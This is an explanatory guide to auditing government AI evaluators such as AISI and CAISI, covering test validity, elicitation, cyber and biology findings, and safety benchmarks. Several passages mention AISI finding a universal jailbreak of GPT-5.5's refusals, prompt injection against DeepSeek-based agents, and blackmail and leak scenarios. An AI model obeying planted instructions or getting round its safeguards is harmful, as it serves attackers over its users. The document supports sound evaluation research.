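# How to audit the scientific validity of a government AI evaluator

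## What government AI evaluators do and what an audit would check

A government AI evaluator is a state body that tests AI models and reports what they can do. Britain set one up in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Evaluators mainly test for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological or chemical weapons. A dangerous-capability finding is an evaluator's statement that a model can or cannot do something of this kind. Ministers, companies and other governments act on these findings, but few can check them, because many of the tests are secret, some of the models are not yet released, and the evaluator keeps the raw data.

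A scientific audit of the evaluator would check whether the test measured the danger named in the finding, whether staff ran it well, whether the results support the conclusion, whether another team would get the same result, and whether anyone with a stake in the outcome pressured the people who wrote the finding. This work differs from retesting the model, and much of it depends more on documents than on computing.

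### The bodies

The British evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's research budget allocates it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million without specifying the period. AISI has no statutory basis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six AI governance arrangements, points out that ministers created AISI by their own decision and that it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, demand changes to one or block a release.

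Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) said would stay within the laboratory. In the second half of 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a presidential order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Most of the center's published findings carry the name CAISI.

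CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers, assessments of foreign models, and unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The same small office must also serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government and advocate against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The mandate doesn't let CAISI require developers to hand over a model. Access comes through contracts, such as the agreements Microsoft has with both CAISI and AISI, described in its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

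The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and draws on its budget. Unlike the other evaluators, it has legal power over companies. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The Act also provides for an AI Board, a Scientific Panel, an Advisory Forum and authorities in 27 member states. Rost judged in 2026 that most of these were not yet working.

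The evaluators also have an international network, which governments founded at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and publish lists of good practice. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The network has no authority over developers or its own members. Rost described it as fraying after the United States withdrew from joint testing, but AISI and CAISI tested a model together in July 2026.

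### One evaluation from start to finish

The model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the joint result on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and days before Moonshot planned to put its weights online. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. The main finding was that Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models at cyberattacks.

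**Access.** An evaluator needs either a copy of the model or a connection to one. AISI and CAISI ran only a selective set of tests on Kimi K3 because of the "specifics" of its hosting, which they did not explain. They tested the American comparison models with the usual safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 account of its methods, also asks for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, the means to train it further, and regular talks with the engineers who know it best. Outsiders normally see none of these arrangements. AISI gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name and lets only named staff see the material. Rost notes that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. An auditor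 therefore starts without a list of the tests that did not take place.

**Choice of tests.** AISI starts with a risk model, which sets out a path from an AI model's ability to a harm, and looks for tests along that path. Question sets marked by software need the fewest resources. Agent tasks, in which the model works alone with tools, and red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand, need more. Uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, internet search, need the most. AISI sorts these tests into three tiers. The light tier takes a few days, the standard tier takes one to two weeks, and the elevated tier takes several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next.

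AISI and CAISI ran two tests on Kimi K3. ExploitBench takes 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench and made it public, so outsiders can use it, but they have only a description of the simulated network. AISI and CAISI also did not list the tests they had to leave out.

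AISI tries to plan each evaluation before the model arrives. Its staff write down the background, methods, scoring rules and the kind of headline claims they expect, and research directors and outside advisers comment on the draft. AISI calls this "preregistration", but the process it describes is an internal review. In medical research, the word usually means lodging the plan in a public register, where readers can later compare it with the results. The plan is probably the most useful document an auditor could ask for, since it shows what the evaluators meant to do before they knew the results.

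Kimi K3 had ten attempts at the simulated network, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and other help that testers give it to bring out its full ability. AISI tunes this help on separate practice tasks, because tuning it on the test itself would inflate the score. The number of attempts and the token limit are public, but the prompts and transcripts are not.

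**Scoring.** A simulated attack is easy to score by counting the steps the model completes. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest openly downloadable model at such work, reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Written answers in biology or chemistry are harder to score. AISI usually has another AI model score them using an expert's rubric, and calibrates that model with scores from human experts. Outsiders get totals and averages, but rarely see a scored answer.

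To place models on one scale, CAISI draws on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each additional 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1). CAISI gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error because its position is based on ExploitBench alone, while every other model's is based on more tasks from more kinds of cyber work. The chart and the margins of error are public, but the record of each attempt, which someone could use to recompute them, is not.

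**Clearance** is the step outsiders see least. AISI's 2024 account mentions quality checks, government security procedures and reporting back to the developer before release. Readers of the published text cannot tell who asked for a change or what was removed. The Kimi K3 assessment is marked as updated on 12 August 2026, with no note of what changed. Clearance can also end without publication, as when CAISI stopped publishing its model reports in 2026.

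**Report.** Some findings name the model, as this one did, while others pool results across models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, but it does not identify any model or company and leaves out the methods of the high-risk tests. Readers can follow the trend, but they cannot match a score to a product and so cannot check the score by testing that product themselves.

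### Validity, reliability, reproducibility, independence

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It asks the model 100 written questions about laboratory work, and the model scores 72. Over the next two days, the model scores 71 and then 72. The test is reliable, meaning that the result changes little when the evaluator repeats the same measurement. A university team then gives the model the same questions and also gets 72. The result is reproducible because others get it too, either by analyzing the same data or, as here, by running the test themselves.

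Now suppose that the questions ask only for textbook facts, while beginners mostly fail at the bench, with contaminated dishes and dead cells. The score of 72 then doesn't support the evaluator's report that the model would seriously help a beginner. All four measurements are misleading, even though they agree. Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning given to a test result, and repeating the test doesn't increase it.

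Reliability can also fail when the test itself is sensible. Kimi K3 got all the way through the simulated network in one of ten attempts, so an evaluator who ran only one attempt would most likely have reported that the model could not do it.

An evaluator is independent if the people who choose the tests, draw the conclusions and decide what to publish do not answer to anyone who gains or loses by the result. If the model's developer had picked the 100 questions, the score might still have been 72 and might have been valid, but readers would have less reason to assume so. The AI Security Institute (AISI) argues for outside evaluators partly on the grounds that they are free from conflicts of interest. The two main government evaluators, AISI and CAISI, are only partly free from them. Both depend on the goodwill of the companies whose models they test. Civil Service World reports that DSIT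 received £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting more AI built and used in Britain, and AISI's £240 million for four years came out of that money. CAISI's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The two errors and who pays for them

An evaluator can miss a real danger (a false negative) or report one that does not exist (a false positive). A miss harms the public, for example when an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network or spread a disease. The developer loses nothing at first, and may gain, because the release goes ahead. A false alarm immediately delays the developer's release and loses it customers. It also keeps the model from users who wanted it for defence or medicine, and people take the evaluator's next warning less seriously. Even an honest evaluator hears far more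 about false alarms than about misses, because a developer who suspects a false alarm will complain loudly, while the future victims of a miss do not know who they are.

The evaluation of Kimi K3 could overstate or understate what the model can do. AISI and CAISI concluded from its one successful attempt that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. But CAISI acknowledges that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built attack route. Real companies may be harder targets. The comparison with American models could understate Kimi K3's ability, because a model that gets only two tests has fewer chances to show what it can do.

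The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s description of its work suggests that misses are the more likely error. It concedes that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train them further, does not use as much computing power as it could, and does not always build special tools for them. Rost also points out that a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Testing in tiers adds to the problem, because if the quick automated tests overlook something, nothing triggers the slower tests that would have caught it. AISI lists how far the quick results can substitute for the deeper ones as an open question. An auditor should ask to see the cases where a model looked harmless after a few days and got no further attention.

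### Who could do the auditing

Academics have the skills to do an audit but the least access. They can use public benchmarks, AISI's free testing software (Inspect) and any model whose weights are online. These are enough to rerun the ExploitBench half of the Kimi K3 work, but not the half that used a simulated network. Academics can also debate methods in advance. For example, NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until 22 February 2027.

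Legislators can ask questions that officials must answer in public. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. In Britain the MP Liam Byrne and colleagues questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI on 30 November, and Byrne posted the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read out two passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. In one, the directors warned, with much stated uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The passages gave the MPs a conclusion but no test results to help them assess it. Burnham then proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories, but he did not propose a similar check on AISI.

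Other evaluators are the best equipped to audit a government evaluator. They can keep secrets, they understand the tests, and AISI already has partnerships with CAISI, the Australian institute and Germany. But they use similar methods, depend on the same companies and want to stay on good terms. AISI and CAISI signed the Kimi K3 finding together, so neither can serve as an outside check on it.

Courts can order an agency to produce documents, and a judge can read sensitive ones in private, but only after someone with standing sues, and the process is usually slow. Journalists can file freedom-of-information requests, but both countries' laws exempt national security and trade secrets, which cover most of what an evaluator holds. Journalists usually learn more from people with inside knowledge. The Associated Press, whose story ABC News republished, learned of the White House arrangement from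 two former officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. Such sources can reveal who put pressure on a finding, but they are much less likely to provide the data.

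## Whether the test measures the danger it claims to measure

An auditor should start with what the evaluator's test measured, because careful staff and good statistics cannot make up for testing the wrong thing. NIST, CAISI's parent body, wrote in a post on CAISI's research questions that many AI evaluations leave it unclear exactly what they measured and whether they measured it validly.

### From a score to a harm

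A test produces a score, such as solving 70% of a set of hacking puzzles. A dangerous-capability finding is about what the model could help people do outside the test. To reach that finding, the evaluator reasons from the score to a general ability, from the ability to uplift (how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it), and from uplift to the likelihood of harm.

An evaluator that infers a model's hacking ability from its score on puzzles assumes that the puzzles are a fair sample of what hackers do. It also assumes that the model solved them by hacking, not by remembering published solutions or exploiting a mistake in the scoring. The evaluator can support these assumptions by showing that the model also does well on fresh tasks, on other tests of the same skill and on real software.

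A capable model doesn't necessarily give attackers uplift. A skilled attacker may not need it, a beginner may not know what to ask it, and its safeguards may block both. The most direct evidence of uplift comes from an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't. If the model can carry out a whole attack by itself, the experiment may be unnecessary, but the evaluator still has to show that an attacker could get the model to do it and couldn't do as well with existing tools.

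Uplift leads to harm only if somebody wants to attack, can get whatever else the attack needs, and the defences fail. Evidence about these conditions comes mostly from outside the test, from intelligence about attackers, records of real incidents, and trials against defended systems, and evaluators often have little of it.

An auditor can break a finding into these steps and note the evaluator's evidence for each. If the evidence shows only general ability, the evaluator should report only general ability.

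### Cyberattacks: puzzles and simulated networks

In April and May 2026, AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since, but these results show how much the choice of test matters.

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each tests a skill such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. When AISI reported on GPT-5.5, it gave that model 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber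 evaluation*. Mythos Preview's score had changed by more than the gap between the two models, perhaps because AISI had rerun or changed the tasks, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking them.

The challenges test skills one at a time, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. A model can score high on single steps and still be unlikely to finish an attack. If it had a 96% chance of getting through each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete all 32 only about 27% of the time (0.96³²). This is why AISI also uses simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step company network on which AISI later tested Kimi K3, and "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system.

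| Model | Expert challenges | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 73%, later 68.6% | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts, later 3 of 10 | No |

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for the newer version and the later figure for GPT-5.5. The two models performed almost equally well on the challenges, but the newer Mythos Preview completed the company network twice as often as GPT-5.5 and was the only model to complete the industrial network. With ten attempts each, the size of that lead is uncertain.

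According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, the name "Mythos Preview" covers both an early internal version and a much stronger one, which Anthropic gave to selected companies on 7 April. AISI's first report described the early version, which was weaker than the one those companies were already using. An auditor should check that the evaluator tested the version that people can get.

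A test's name can also mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", a test named after industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. As AISI itself pointed out, the failure therefore doesn't show that the model was poor at attacking industrial equipment.

Tests also stop measuring how capable models are when the models get too good at them. AISI has only six challenges that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit on computing. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the limit. These results show that the models are good, but not how good. The company network is also becoming too easy. By July the most capable American models were getting through most of it.

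As in the Kimi K3 test, the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also had no software to detect or block an intruder, and AISI gave the model initial access to the network. A model that sets off many alarms can therefore succeed in the simulation, even though a real security team might remove it from the network at the second step of its attack.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody has gained access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI was careful to limit its conclusion in this way, but it still treated one network it had built as typical of those at many small companies. An auditor could check whether the network is typical by asking penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, how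 it compares with the ones they see.

These tests had no human participants, so any claim about uplift depends on whether an attacker could get the model to cooperate. For GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that got round the model's refusals on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. It therefore remained unclear whether the public could get access to the model's well-established abilities.

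Evaluators should specify which skill they mean by "cyber capability", because exploiting a known weakness is different from finding an unknown one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test the first skill, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Evidence from real software about the second skill is mixed. After Anthropic gave companies access to the model, 21 organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and companies doing that much extra searching might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

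The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says that AI companies have seen criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. This shows that attackers want help from AI, but not how many of their attacks would have failed without it.

### Biology: questions, laboratory work and uplift studies

Although an evaluator can test a model on a simulated company, it cannot have a volunteer grow a dangerous virus. Findings about biological weapons therefore depend on substitutes, and each substitute adds an assumption.

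Written questions are the cheapest and safest kind of test, but they miss the ways that beginners fail in the lab, and they may not even separate one model from another. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, seven American and Chinese models all scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the same models scored from 17% to 74%. The contrast shows that models with similar amounts of knowledge can differ widely in what they can do, though MMLU-Pro is not a weapons test and CAISI didn't present it as one.

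Laboratory tasks come closer to the danger, but the more closely a task resembles dangerous work, the greater the risk that the evaluator trains somebody to do harm. In its comments on a NIST draft about misuse, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) supported replacing work that closely matches a dangerous procedure with comparable, safer tasks. This is sensible, but the evaluator has to assume that a person who succeeds at the safer task would also succeed at the dangerous procedure. Specialists could test part of that assumption by comparing the steps at which people usually fail in each. If the safer task omits the hardest step of the dangerous procedure, the test will overstate the danger.

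Uplift studies directly measure a model's effect on people. They compare it with a baseline that NAAIMES (2026), the evaluators' international network, calls a "status quo" in its best-practice document. The usual design is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and time, and compare how many succeed. Without random assignment, volunteers who choose the AI group might already be better at using computers or at biology.

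What the result means depends on the comparison group. If its members have only a textbook, the measured effect includes help they could have found online without the model. Giving them internet access isolates what the model adds, which is nearer to what a government wants to know. This baseline changes over time, though, since search engines now give AI-written answers. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the methodological difficulties of such trials.

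*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot of this kind. Inexperienced people tried to carry out a complex procedure common in biological research, some with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the others with only the internet. The study had too few participants to give a statistically significant result, but this doesn't mean that o1 gave no uplift. Suppose each group had ten people, and six succeeded with the model and three without it. The model would seem to have doubled the success rate, yet a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The pilot was more useful for its observations of people working with the model, which helped the researchers identify several points where controls might limit misuse.

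Such evidence also arrives slowly. OpenAI had replaced o1 with stronger models before the study's results came out in December 2025. A null result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one. A positive result is more likely to hold for newer models, since they generally know more, though stricter safeguards could cancel the gain. To separate the effects of knowledge and safeguards, the Johns Hopkins center suggested giving some groups in the same study versions of the model with different levels of safeguards. If people do well with the version without safeguards and badly with the protected one, the model can help them and the safeguards are working.

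NIST announced SP 2400-801, its draft guide to uplift studies, on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The draft is too new for an auditor to judge earlier findings by it. Once it is final, an auditor can ask CAISI whether its own uplift studies follow it and, where they don't, why not.

Until better trials exist, the wording of test results matters a great deal. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That may be a good reason for caution, but it partly reflects how weak the tests were. An auditor should check that nobody higher up the reporting chain has shortened it to "the model can help novices make biological weapons".

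### The score for agreeing with Beijing

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, mostly on performance, price and security. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's version of events. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

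CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Most Americans would use the model in English, where the difference is two or three percentage points.

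CAISI doesn't say in its announcement who wrote the list of narratives, who decided that they were misleading, or who graded the answers. These are the main things to know about a political measure. An auditor would want the list, the evidence against each item, and a sample of answers to give to graders who don't know which model wrote them.

It is also unclear what the "CCP alignment score" measures. CAISI used it again, with more questions, to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's page on that evaluation defines the score as the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question, but presents the results as a measure of censorship. A model can be censored without agreeing with any talking points, for example if it refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a model that repeats a true talking point misleads nobody. Kimi K2 scored about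 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned readers not to compare these numbers with the earlier DeepSeek scores, because the questions had changed.

The way people ask also affects how a model answers. Months before CAISI's report, the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) got DeepSeek R1 to call Xi a dictator and describe concentration camps in Xinjiang, without any advanced jailbreaking. One person's trial of one model doesn't refute an average over 190 questions, but it does show that the model had not simply lost the information. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) tried to make its questions less dependent on wording by turning Chinese news stories into general questions without names, dates or places. It put them to DeepSeek R1 and an American model in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese.

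There is a reasonable case for measuring censorship in a security evaluation. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) argued that DeepSeek "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". The covertness matters because someone using an app built on a DeepSeek model may not know the model is there, whereas readers of a state newspaper know who publishes it. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) reports that Chinese propaganda officials suppressed talk of a "man-made disaster" after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, although the phrase accurately described the collapsed schools. A student who asked a chatbot about the earthquake and got the official version might never learn that there was another. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had also told CAISI to look for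 "malign foreign influence", so the subject was within its mandate.

Still, the evidence covers only the first step, from a score to a general tendency. CAISI's announcement does not show that the answers changed users' beliefs, or that any such change harmed national security. The score also covers only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated false claims from Washington or Moscow would not lose points for it. That suits a study of Chinese influence but not a general comparison of how truthful the models are. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, avoided this problem in its study of foreign-policy bias by giving models the same set of more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek's preferences resembled those of other models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation.

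The measure belongs in a report on foreign influence, under its own heading, with the questions and grading rules published. It is not a dangerous-capability finding and should not be used to support one. CAISI's report has stronger evidence on security. When attackers planted instructions in material an AI agent was reading, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the leading American models.

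### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In July 2026, a group of independent researchers audited four of the public benchmarks for failures like this (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?*). They tested whether one safety score could stand in for another, and whether the scores mostly reflected a model's general capability. They ran the benchmarks with the official software on up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant malicious instructions for an agent to find, and AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. To measure general capability, the researchers averaged each model's results on two exams, MMLU (broad academic knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

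Spearman's correlation compares how two tests rank the same models. It is +1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. By this measure, how closely R-Judge tracked capability depended on the scoring method. Averaging each model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records gave a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU and +0.49 with GPQA. Scoring the same answers only by how often the model recognized safe records gave +0.16 and +0.07.

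Outside the four benchmarks, more knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), although this weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability among the original 21 (+0.08). The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that safety benchmarks just measure capability, because some scores largely do and others hardly do at all.

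The audit's firmest result needs no correlation. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). Consider a program that labels everything unsafe. Its recall is 1, and its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, which in R-Judge is 0.527. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum:

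F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

A program that always gives the same answer, without processing the questions, scores higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. An auditor can run such a program on an evaluator's private test in an afternoon.

AgentHarm is weak in a different way, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the study, had the safest score of the 18 models, 0.89 out of 1. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them. Limited ability alone doesn't guarantee a good score, since the equally limited Mistral-Nemo got 0.35. Only the transcripts could show which models refused and which tried and failed. This difference matters to someone choosing a model, because a model that fails today may succeed after an upgrade.

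The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. This isn't a flaw, because they test different behaviours, but it means that no single benchmark can serve as an overall safety score. Two tests that measured much the same thing did agree. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with a separate test of whether jailbroken models comply with harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit is small. With only seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between two of the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02). They ran each model once per benchmark, and only five models completed AgentDojo. Their two exams test knowledge but not tool use, so adjusting for capability leaves out much of what makes an agent capable. They planned the later stages after seeing earlier results and call the whole analysis exploratory.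 All the models in the main study date from 2024 and 2025.

A safety score that correlates strongly with general capability may be measuring that capability instead of safety, but a government evaluator should expect the correlation in a hacking score. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in AI. An auditor should ask whether the government learns anything from the secret test that it could not learn from a public exam. If a model's rank on the public exam predicts its rank on the secret test almost perfectly, the evaluator needs other evidence that it has measured a specific danger.

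## Whether the test was run properly and drew out the model's full ability

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks. If it didn't cheat, it can do at least those 40. It may have failed the other 60 because they were too hard, but it may also have run out of tokens, lacked a tool, misread the instructions or refused. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators raise that bound by drawing out more of the model's ability (elicitation), and attackers, who have no deadline, can keep raising it after the evaluator has published. An auditor has to find out how hard the evaluator tried to raise it, and whether it tried equally hard with every model it compared.

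### What changes a score

The token limit matters more than it used to. Older agents soon lost track of long tasks, as AISI explained in a post on cyber tests, so raising the limit mostly added expense. Newer agents keep making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limit changes both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of AI progress. AISI used seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Tasks that take human experts longer also took the models more tokens, and newer models gained the most from a higher limit. A fixed limit is therefore most misleading for the newest models on the hardest tasks, which governments most want to know about.

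An auditor can check whether the token limit was too low by using the evaluator's logs to see how many tokens the model had used each time it solved a task. If many of the successes came shortly before the cut-off, a higher limit would probably have produced more.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task also affects its score. AISI staff explain in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that results are usually reported as "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 65% figure is more relevant if an attacker could retry unnoticed, and the 10% figure if a security team would catch the attacker after the first failure. Either measure is fair if the evaluator uses the same one for every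 model.

Tools and prompts affect the score in less predictable ways. A model may know how to solve a task but put its answer where the marking software doesn't look. Refusals usually count as failures, so a cautious model can seem incapable. Developers also add filters that block dangerous requests, and an evaluator who leaves them on measures the filters as well as the model.

Tuning on the test itself inflates the score, so it is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability. *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests dividing a test into three parts: two to five questions to experiment with, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the published score. This is hard with a small test, because a 30-question maths exam would leave only six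 to nine questions for the published score.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Consistent with this, AISI separately found that it performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. CAISI described its set-up in more detail than most evaluators do, so readers can see how each choice could have biased the comparison.

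For the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. The five models in CAISI's table are so close in maths that even a 5% drop would have put GLM-5.2 last on all three tests, instead of second on one and third on another. CAISI does not say whether the other models also got a prompt from their developers. If they didn't, the choice favoured GLM-5.2. An auditor could read some of the answers GLM-5.2 gave without the prompt to find out whether the prompt improved its reasoning or just made its answers easier to mark.

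CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 called FP8, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the weights need but rounds their values. CAISI chose it because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. That makes sense if the government wants to know what ordinary users get, but an attacker with enough hardware can run the uncompressed model. If compression made GLM-5.2 any less capable, the choice also favoured its American rivals.

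To rule out such a loss, and any mistakes in the set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two exams, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME 2026 (competition maths). This was a sensible check, but CAISI did not print the two sets of scores side by side, and it left AIME 2026 out of its results table. Both exams also consist of single questions, so a fault that spoiled one step in a hundred would hardly affect their scores. The same fault could ruin many of the ExploitBench attempts, which allow up to 300 messages each.

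CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, not through Z.ai's public service. This kept the test questions away from Z.ai and ensured that the company could not change the model during testing. It also meant that GLM-5.2 ran without any filters Z.ai may use on its service, while the American models in the safeguards tests had their developers' filters switched on. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. This result fairly describes what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but it is not a fair comparison of Z.ai's service with OpenAI's. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results.

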